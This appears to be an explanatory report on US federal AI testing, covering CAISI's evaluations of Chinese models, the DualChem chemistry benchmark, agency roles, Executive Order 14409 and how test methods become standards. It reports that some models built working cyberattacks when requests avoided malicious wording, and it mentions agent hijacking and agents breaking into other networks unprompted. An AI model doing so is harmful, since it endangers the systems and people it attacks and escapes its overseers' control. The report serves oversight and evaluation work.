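| Model | Published | Capability | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, below GPT-5 on agent tasks | Repeated about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months behind | Cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
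| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, about 6 months behind | No public hijacking attack succeeded |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Above GLM-5.2 in cyber tests, far below the best American models | Did not refuse to develop attacks |

The eight-month figure in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* comes from *item response theory*, a method for scoring exams. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from 35 models' results on 16 benchmarks, using the same equation as the simple mixed model described earlier. It puts ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's results were close to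 those of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

A single figure for a model's lag is easy to understand, but it depends on which subjects CAISI includes and how much weight each gets. Here CAISI weighted five subjects equally. A model's lag can vary by subject. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cyber skills, where it matched Claude Opus 4.6.

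GLM-5.2's safeguards were also uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. A filter that reacts to malicious wording will miss a user who requests an attack without using such wording. Because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, anyone can download it, and users who run it privately can remove its refusals altogether.

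CAISI and the UK's AISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step cyber range, "The Last Ones", in one of ten attempts, about three months after the first model to do so, though on average it reached only step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. CAISI and AISI called these results preliminary because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run.

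### Are the comparisons fair?

Critics of the DeepSeek assessments can object to the models CAISI chose for comparison, the political language around the results and the use of tests that outsiders can't inspect.

The choice of models matters most in the cost comparison. In 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. The claim rested on a single American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. A result from one small model doesn't support a general claim about American prices, though comparing models of similar ability is reasonable, since a buyer wants the cheapest one that can do the job.

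For V4 Pro, CAISI explained how it chose an American model for comparison. It ruled out models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This time the Chinese model was usually cheaper, costing between 53% less and 41% more than the American one. The rule still favors small American models over better-known flagships, but readers can now evaluate it.

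The security comparisons have a similar problem. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with all the safeguards their customers get, including separate filters. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with only the models' built-in safeguards. This is the right comparison for a company that plans to download and run a model, but CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own online service might behave differently.

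Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the 2025 results by declaring that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI". CAISI was more careful, warning in statements quoted by MeriTalk that its measurements had "methodological limitations" and that including a model was not a claim that it was superior. A blog post by Winsome Marketing, which is not an authority on AI testing, argued that the government's assignment presupposed its conclusion, but accepted that DeepSeek's security flaws appeared to be real.

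CAISI's later assessments are evidence against the idea that its results were decided in advance. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported that the model was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An agency producing propaganda would probably have left these findings out. The choice of questions is still political, because CAISI has instructions to look for foreign influence in adversaries' models but none to look for American influence in American models. That affects which faults the public hears about more than whether the reported faults are real.

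The secret tests are harder to assess. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from a few benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Who can see it | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI only | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Its maker and a few outsiders | 46% | 79% |
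| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Public | 74% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90% | 96% |

A fault in PortBench is a less likely explanation for the large gap there because the gap is about as large on ARC-AGI-2, which an independent foundation wrote, and on the hacking benchmark, which anyone can inspect. CAISI also committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. The older public tests can't separate the models well because both score near the top, and some of the tests' questions may have been in the training data.

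V4 Pro was therefore probably further behind than DeepSeek's figures suggested, though the estimated gap of eight months is less certain. CAISI promised a fuller description of PortBench, but having an outside group run the test under a confidentiality agreement would resolve more of the uncertainty.

### DualChem

CAISI also worked with Scale AI, a private company that sells testing services to businesses and governments, to build a test called DualChem. Scale AI signed a joint research agreement with the center in February 2025 and published DualChem, the first result, on October 28, 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop.

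DualChem's 600 questions are ambiguous and cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, where the same method could produce a medicine or a poison. Earlier benchmarks mostly used obviously harmful requests and tested whether the model refused. Experts selected the DualChem questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The benchmark measures whether the model's answers are correct, and whether its assessment of a question's danger matches that of experts and affects whether it answers.

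Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. They often disagreed with the experts about how dangerous a question was. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

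Answering an ambiguous question isn't necessarily a failure, since most people who ask about synthesis are students or chemists, and a model that refused them all would be useless to them. The missing pattern is more worrying, because it suggests that recognizing a risk has little effect on what the models do. It is also hard to tell from an accuracy of 67% how dangerous a model is, because a wrong answer might ruin a novice's attempt or cause an accident, and a right one might be available in any textbook. Scale wants to know how much a model helps a novice, but measuring that directly takes a trial with a comparison group.

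## Which federal agencies are charged with testing AI, and how do they divide the work?

No law puts a single agency in charge of testing AI. The federal provisions for testbeds come from a research plan, two statutes, an executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and a policy plan. Most of them allow or recommend testbeds without requiring anyone to build one.

### From the 2016 research plan to the AI Action Plan

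The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, which the Obama administration published in October 2016, called for more AI testbeds. Agencies hold sensitive data that they can't give to outsiders, so the plan suggested letting university and company researchers work with it in secure testbeds at the agencies. But the plan described priorities for the government as a whole and didn't set any agency's research agenda, so it is hard to trace a particular testbed back to it. Ten years later, AITE deals with the same problem of giving outside researchers access to sensitive data.

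Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as part of a defense bill that became law on January 1, 2021. The act required NIST to write a risk management framework within two years, and NIST published it in January 2023. The act also set up a program of AI research institutes, mostly at universities, which may use their funding for testbeds but are not required to. These can include testbeds where users in a particular industry evaluate a system before deploying it. The government has since funded more than two dozen institutes, but they mainly do research and training.

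The most direct provision is in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which says that NIST's director "may" establish testbeds, including virtual ones, to examine the weaknesses and conditions that lead AI systems to fail or that attackers can exploit. The director therefore has the authority to build testbeds but is not required to, and the provision included no dedicated funding. Dioptra, AITE and CAISI's replica office suite all fit the description, although NIST started Dioptra before Congress passed the act.

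Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed NIST to help make testbeds available, working with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. It gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan its own testbeds and evaluation tools, which had to cover at least nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy-security threats. The order also required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. NIST released its new version of Dioptra in July 2024, about 270 days after the order.

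Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, which ended the basis for compulsory reporting. Dioptra, CAISI and the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic all continued, probably because NIST's own statutes allow it to test AI and the developers had agreed to take part.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that CAISI lead tests of frontier models for national-security risks, alongside agencies with expertise in weapons and hacking. For ordinary uses of AI, it recommends that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation invest in testbeds for fields such as agriculture, transportation and health care. The testbeds would help researchers try new systems in realistic settings and bring them to market, which is a different goal from finding out how existing products fail. The plan also asks NIST to publish guidance so that agencies can do their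 own evaluations of the systems they use.

### What each agency brings

The Energy Department's national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and three of them design and maintain nuclear weapons. Their most distinctive contribution is secret knowledge about those weapons, since American law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for the weapons, tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret setting. They later helped Anthropic build a classifier for nuclear questions by giving the company a list of warning signs that it was allowed to see.

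The department also uses the word "testbed" for other things. Scientists use Argonne National Laboratory's AI Testbed to try out new kinds of AI chips, but they learn little from it about how a model fails. The department also leads the Genesis Mission, a program mainly for using AI to speed up research rather than testing AI. NIST joined the program in August through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

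The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign networks and protects the government's most sensitive ones. Its specialists can judge whether a model's attack would work against a serious defender. In 2023 the agency founded an AI Security Center, which it now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11) directs the NSA, through this center and alongside the defense and energy secretaries and the director of national intelligence, to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

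The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems. It knows which software these organizations run and how slowly they patch it, so it can help testers judge how much damage a cyberattack by an AI model would do. It can also issue binding directives to civilian agencies.

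CISA, the NSA and CAISI also divide up the reporting of incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system causes the trouble in a control incident. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network. The Vanguard USA reports that under the October practices, organizations send CISA any legally required cybersecurity reports and voluntarily share the AI-specific details with CAISI and the NSA. The practices also encourage sharing near-misses, which could give testers ideas for new scenarios before anyone is harmed.

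The Defense Department tests AI that it plans to use. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Congress created in 1983, oversees trials of major weapons and other systems under realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress. The people who will operate the system take part, so the trials can reveal problems that a test of the model alone would miss, such as soldiers trusting a wrong target identification. The department also runs the National Cyber Range for testing cyberattacks and defenses, and its Chief Digital and AI Office has developed software and guidance for testing AI.

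Outsiders now find it harder to learn who is responsible for this work. The department recently renamed the Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website lists only two officials, and that the Pentagon would not confirm who runs Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for command and intelligence. The department says existing programs will continue without interruption, which may well be true of its testing, but the public can't check.

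The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the whole government can use, and it has an agreement with CAISI on testing AI for procurement. Procurement tests could catch failures that the national-security tests leave out, such as errors in summarizing benefit claims, which an agency would need to know about before using a model for that work. The government's buying power could also give developers a commercial reason to take part in tests, as face recognition companies already have. But a purchasing test mainly helps when it resembles the agency's own work, and a benefits office would learn little from a general ranking of models about how well they handle its claims.

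### How the TRAINS Taskforce connects the agencies

CAISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 and chairs it. The founding members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department (including ten of its laboratories), CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. Members contribute experts, equipment, and test methods and take part in joint red-team exercises.

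TRAINS lets a developer agree on access with CAISI, which then brings in specialists from other agencies. Otherwise, the developer might need separate agreements with a nuclear laboratory, a health agency and the NSA, each with its own security rules. The arrangement also helps the agencies, because a nuclear expert can advise on a model's answers while CAISI's engineers set up the AI agent and run the test.

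The main weakness of the TRAINS taskforce is that its members have other jobs. Congress didn't create it, and agencies can take their experts back if they need them elsewhere. The taskforce also covers only national security and public safety, so it has no obvious place for a specialist in, say, hiring or tax advice.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that created a second route for testing advanced models and gave other agencies the leading role. He had planned to sign it in May but called off the ceremony. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several technology executives had objected to the earlier draft and that the signed version was narrower.

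The order applies to models with advanced cyber capabilities. According to the text that the White House issued, the process works like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberspace, along with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Defense Department officials.
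3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on would qualify.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the company's secrets and the model itself.
5. The government and the developer choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

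The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, who get it before everyone else, so the public release may come well after the government's review ends. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order doesn't specify what happens if the testers find something alarming on day 29. It also states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

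The order is less clear about the NSA director's powers. It tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to individual models, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both and objects that no outsider could catch the director's mistakes. That reading seems plausible, although the director must consult several other officials. The Federation also points out that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Their selection matters commercially as well as for security, because a bank or utility that gets a powerful model early can fix its software before its competitors can.

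NIST has only a small role. The agencies must consult it, through the Commerce Secretary, when they design the process, but it isn't among those the NSA's director consults about a determination. The order doesn't mention CAISI, even though CAISI had been testing models' hacking skills before release since 2024. There is a good argument for giving the job to the NSA, since the benchmarks are classified and its staff know the most about attacks. But CAISI has more experience getting models to work as agents, and its work with o1 shows how easily testers can underestimate a model by setting it up badly. The result will depend a lot on whether the two share staff and methods.

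The Treasury's leading role in a test of hacking skills makes more sense alongside another part of the order, which has the Treasury form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. A test that finds a model can break into banks is much more useful if someone then warns the banks. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

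The Congressional Research Service also lists ways the process could miss dangerous models. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Collecting details of the most capable models in government systems would also attract spies. The Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers that know this may feel less free to decline than the order's wording suggests.

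The agencies had until August 1 to finish the benchmarks and the framework. According to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the framework was ready by the deadline and talks on the next steps had begun. Beyond that, the public knows little more than what the order says. The threshold is classified, so outsiders can't work out which models it covers. Finishing the framework on time shows that the agencies could agree on a procedure within 60 days, but not how well the tests work.

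### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

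The Super Intelligence Force's main task is to write a report. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter gives it 120 days to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on October 16 that the group was starting work, so the report should be due in the first half of February 2027. The standards for advanced models could be important for NIST, depending on who writes them.

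The Super Intelligence Force has little formal authority. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that Trump's announcement did not indicate any oversight powers, and that nothing released by then gave the Force a role in enforcing the voluntary accord six companies signed in September. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force is to review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents and recommend a stronger response under existing authorities. It can also consider whether the law should require laboratories to report incidents, which implies that it can't impose that requirement itself. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized the Force for lacking a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

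It has begun to supervise the accord anyway. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the Force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on dates. By December 31, the companies are to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will put controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The public deadlines put some pressure on the companies, since anyone can see whether they have hired an auditor. But the companies choose the auditors, and missing a date would apparently have no legal consequence.

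The Force could still change how the agencies divide their work, because its leaders can settle disputes that CAISI can't. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including parts of the NSA's work, and Michael is a senior official in the department that the NSA belongs to. The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which is its main contact with the Force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, that group coordinates investigations and lawsuits involving AI. It might use test results as evidence, but its published duties don't include testing models.

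### Gaps and overlaps

The overlap is greatest in cybersecurity. CAISI tests models' hacking skills under its agreements with developers, while the NSA does so under Executive Order 14409. A developer with a new model might have to support two federal tests in the same month, in addition to its own tests and those of outside auditors. Some duplication is useful, as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI found when they tested o1 separately and compared results. It is most useful when the testers share their results, which classification can prevent.

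Other failures get much less attention:

| Failure | Federal testing of new models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | CAISI; the NSA under Executive Order 14409 | Developers that decline |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | CAISI and TRAINS members | The classified benchmarks of Executive Order 14409, which cover only cyber skills |
| Planted instructions | CAISI | Most agents that businesses build on top of a model |
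| Uninstructed actions by agents | Voluntary practices for developers' own tests | Any independent check that developers follow them |
| Errors in ordinary work | AITE, for a few narrow tasks; GSA, for government purchases | Most commercial uses |
| Harm in use | The Defense Department, for its own systems | Most workplaces and homes |

There is a gap in timing that the table doesn't show. Executive Order 14409 ties the government's access to a planned release, but many of the incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still training or testing their agents. A model that breaks into another company's servers in July may not reach the government's testers until September. Developers can ask for an early determination of whether a model under development is covered, but that determination assesses the model's hacking ability and doesn't check whether the developer's test environment is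 secure.

Some sectors have their own regulators to deal with ordinary errors. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI medical devices before they go on sale, but it relies mostly on the manufacturer's evidence. A general-purpose chatbot that gives medical advice, or an agent that screens job applicants, may reach millions of people without any federal test of how well it does the job. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company has deceived its customers, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

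A business can try out a customer-service agent and drop it if it gives the wrong refunds, but it can't find out by trial and error whether a model will help someone attack the power grid. Ordinary failures are also too varied for any agency to test them all. These are reasons to leave most testing for ordinary failures to companies and their customers, but they are weaker when the person harmed by a mistake didn't choose the system. An applicant whom an AI agent wrongly rejects can't switch to a different agent and probably never learns what happened. The CHIPS and Science Act already permits NIST to build testbeds for such cases, so the government could start testing without a new law. Bills such as the TEST AI Act would go further by directing agencies to build testbeds.

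## How does a test method become a standard?

A test method that only NIST uses has little effect on what companies sell or agencies buy. It matters more once other laboratories can run it and get the same results, and even more once a contract or law requires it. Testing for agent hijacking is a useful example because CAISI has already done the early work.

### From a testbed to a contract

The process starts with a measurement problem. Suppose an agency wants to buy an email agent, and two vendors claim that theirs resists planted instructions. Each vendor used its own attacks, so the agency can't compare the claims. Someone has to try out a common method in a testbed. In CAISI's experiments, attacks developed for one model worked far more often than older attacks, so the method must specify how much effort testers should put into developing attacks, as well as which tasks to use.

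Next, several laboratories run the method on the same system. Measurement scientists distinguish *repeatability*, how closely one laboratory's results agree when it repeats a test, from *reproducibility*, how closely the results of different laboratories agree. Let s_r be the standard deviation of repeated results within a laboratory, and s_L the standard deviation of the laboratories' long-run averages. A single result from a randomly chosen laboratory then has a standard deviation of

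s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²)

Suppose an agent's hijacking rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points when one laboratory repeats the test, and the laboratories' averages have a standard deviation of 8 points. Then s_R is about 8.5 points. Two laboratories testing the same agent could get results 20 points apart, and the agency would need a gap of about 24 points between products tested at different laboratories to be 95% confident that one was better. More runs at each laboratory would barely help. The laboratories have to find out why they disagree, perhaps because they read a rule about internet access differently, then tighten the instructions and try again.

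AI testing has had little of this. Even when CAISI and the UK's AISI tested o1 together, each ran its own tests, so the results don't show how closely the two would agree on the same test.

Once a method works reasonably well, NIST can publish it as a guideline, as it is doing with its draft on benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2. NIST usually asks for comments but doesn't need anyone's agreement. To make the method a standard, NIST or someone else submits a draft to a standards body, where a committee of companies, researchers and officials revises it until they reach consensus. Consensus means general agreement after the committee has considered objections, so one company can't block a text. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national members then vote on the draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes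 are against.

The published standard is voluntary until a procurement officer puts it in a contract, or a regulator or legislature refers to it in a rule. The vendor then has to show that its product complies, a process called *conformity assessment*. Depending on the contract, the vendor may simply declare compliance or may have to hire a laboratory.

Some documents gain legal significance without going through a standards body. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, offers a possible defense to companies that follow NIST's risk-management guidance for generative AI.

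### Why NIST contributes drafts

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 explains much of NIST's approach. Federal agencies, especially the military, had long written their own specifications for goods that industry already had standards for. The act requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards unless doing so would be illegal or impractical, in which case they must explain why to the White House budget office. It also requires them to take part in standards bodies where that fits their work, and assigns NIST to coordinate public and private standards activity.

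Companies are also more likely to follow a voluntary standard that they helped write, and an international standard can spare them from testing the same product differently for each country. The disadvantage is that companies help write the tests for their own products. Federal policy expects consensus bodies to balance different interests and hear appeals, but a large developer can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, and a small consumer group usually can't.

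Federal computer security is an exception. The Commerce Secretary can make some of NIST's standards compulsory for federal agencies, and has done so with NIST's rules for encryption products.

### How far AI testing has come

NIST began its "zero drafts" pilot in March 2025 to speed up the middle of this process. The people it consulted wanted both quick standards and contributions from a wider range of experts, which are hard to combine. NIST therefore collects comments and writes a thorough draft before a standards body starts work. It proposes topics, publishes an outline, uses the responses to write a full draft, then revises and submits it. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists the four topics NIST first proposed, from which it chose two.

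The draft on documenting datasets and models is further along. NIST published an outline in September 2025 and a full text in July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the draft as a set of templates that would make public documentation comparable, with advice on common difficulties. The templates list the facts a developer should or could publish. The comment period closed on September 16, and NIST said its next revision might be the final one.

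The draft on TEVV is moving more slowly. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025) dates the outline to July 29, 2025, and a year later NIST had still published only the outline. The finished draft is meant to give organizations a general framework for planning tests, and NIST has said it won't focus on specific methods. An agency buying an email agent would learn from it how to define its requirements and look for a suitable test, but probably not which attacks to run.

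Business has welcomed the approach. In *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025), the US Chamber of Commerce praised it as a way to reach voluntary standards based on industry expertise. It is still unknown whether the approach saves time. The first full draft came almost 17 months after the pilot began, and a standards body may still change the text substantially.

Work on agents is at an earlier stage. CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents from different makers work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a website may need to know whose agent is placing an order. By March, NIST had received about 400 responses to its questions about agent security and held a workshop on classifying the tools that agents use. It listed guidelines on agent security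 as upcoming. The October practices for handling incidents cover part of that subject, but they are guidance for developers and evaluators and don't contain a test that a laboratory could run and score.

A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), known as SC 42, is doing the most advanced international work. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, such as assigning responsibility, assessing risks and auditing itself. A certificate under this standard is evidence that a company has such a management system, not that any of its models passed a test. The committee is also producing a series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119. An overview published in 2025 applies general software-testing standards to AI, which helps with planning but is far from providing a common hijacking score.

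### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST does some of this work through its AI Consortium, which it renamed and reorganized on May 29, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, one of the consortium's six task groups develops the zero draft on TEVV. Another writes standard templates, or "cards", for describing datasets, models and tests. A good test card would show a buyer which version of a model the testers ran and how hard they tried to make it fail.

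The other four groups are further from standards. One identifies gaps in evaluation science, and another is building a toolkit for NIST's ARIA program. A third works with the intelligence agencies' research arm on problems such as leaked information and flawed reasoning, so that analysts can use language models more safely. The last shares ideas about measuring chemical and biological risks.

Members sign a research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise, data or products. NIST chooses suitable applicants on a first-come, first-served basis and expects to review new applications about twice a year, according to MeriTalk (2026). This is a reasonable way to find people with useful skills, but it does nothing to balance the interests of AI developers against those of buyers and people affected by AI's mistakes.

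The lack of public records that FedScoop complained about would matter more if the consortium's discussions shaped a standard, because anyone who objects to a clause needs to know what evidence supported it. The zero drafts partly remedy this, since written comments on them become part of the public record. Publishing the task groups' minutes would be an easy further step.

### Cryptographic module validation

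NIST already runs a program in which private laboratories test commercial cryptographic modules and the government checks their work. A *cryptographic module* is the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must generally use modules validated by this program, which NIST runs jointly with Canada. *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a NIST page updated in November 2026, reports over 1,000 active validated modules.

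The requirements are in a federal standard called FIPS 140-3. An earlier version, FIPS 140-2, was the basis for an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. NIST then adopted that international standard, with some changes, in FIPS 140-3.

The steps in NIST's *Modules In Process* are roughly these:

1. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module against a detailed list of requirements.
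2. The laboratory sends the government its documents and a signed letter recommending validation. For some submissions, NIST also collects a fee.
3. Government staff make a quick check and return any package that has obvious problems.
4. The package waits for a reviewer.
5. The reviewers send comments, and the laboratory answers them, with more testing if necessary.
6. After a final check, NIST assigns a certificate number and adds the module to a public list.

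*Accreditation* allows the government to rely on private laboratories. NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) assesses whether a laboratory has competent staff, suitable equipment and sound records for a particular kind of test. It does not assess the quality of the products tested. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. The risk of losing its accreditation and the government's review both discourage this.

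The review has also caused long delays. Waits for FIPS 140-3 reviews rose from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 in May 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. In 2024 the program issued interim certificates, which required a less rigorous review and were valid for two years instead of the usual five. Testing laboratories disagree about how much this helped. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) called the queue "much improved", but Lawlor (2025), who runs another laboratory, told a conference that the measures hadn't significantly shortened the process.

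By January 2026, the 30 most recent validations had taken an average of 348 days, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The program's manager put the backlog at about six months. Most of the delay was waiting time. The sec-certs project tracked an Amazon module that spent at least 377 days in the process, 329 of them before a reviewer started on it (*FIPS 140 MIP entry*). It also recorded an Intel module that spent 250 of at least 341 days waiting.

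The queue for a reviewer has since become much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for November 24, 2026, contains 182 modules, down from 236 in September 2025. Of the 174 that it names, these are the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | Modules |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | 12 |
| Under review | 72 |
| Back with the laboratory | 65 |
| Government checking the laboratory's answers | 20 |
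| Fee payment or final check | 5 |

Eight of the 12 had been waiting less than a month. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been waiting more than 11 months. The list gives only the date each module reached its current stage, so the average total time can't be calculated from it. But the process takes many months. SafeLogic submitted a module on May 19 and expected its certificate before the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). In late November, the government was still checking the laboratory's answers.

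For buyers, the wait starts when the product comes out. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Hurst (2026) calculates in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that the certificate followed about 19 months later. About 13 of those months came after OpenSSL's developers announced their submission.

NIST wants to cut validation time to days, mainly through automation. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe tools that would let companies test their own products and report the results directly to NIST in a standard format. Reviewers would no longer have to read hundreds of pages for each module, but the government would depend more on the companies' own tests.

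### What would carry over to AI

This division of labor could carry over to AI testing. NIST doesn't have to test every product itself if it can write clear requirements, accredit laboratories and check their reports. The encryption program also shows how purchasing creates demand for testing. Vendors put up with the wait because federal customers need validated modules. Certificates lose their value over time, which pushes vendors toward the newer standard. The last ones issued under FIPS 140-2 moved to "historical" status on September 21, 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*).

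The tests themselves are much harder to copy for AI. For a given key and message, a standard encryption algorithm such as AES has one correct output, which any laboratory can check. NIST can also publish the requirements without spoiling the test, because a vendor that builds a module to pass them ends up with working encryption. Published AI test questions can end up in training data, so laboratories testing AI would need secret tasks and a steady supply of new ones.

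Updates are a problem even for encryption. In its description of the automation project, NIST warns that a patch can invalidate the validated configuration, so users have to choose between staying up to date and staying validated. AI developers often change their models within months, so after a 348-day review, the certificate might arrive for a model the developer had already replaced. A developer that fixed a hijacking flaw during the review would have to start again or sell an uncertified version.

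An AI certificate would also cover less than buyers might assume. Hurst points out that running a validated encryption module on an untested operating system puts it outside the tested configuration. A new tool or different instructions could change an agent's test results far more than a different operating system changes encryption. Buyers would therefore learn little from a model's certificate about the thousands of agents that businesses build on it.

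Accreditation could start with the parts of AI testing that change slowly, such as isolating the test, keeping complete logs and calculating uncertainty correctly. To check competence, an accreditor could give every laboratory the same agent with several known weaknesses and count how many each laboratory finds. This would not tie laboratories to a fixed set of attacks.

### Standards now or later?

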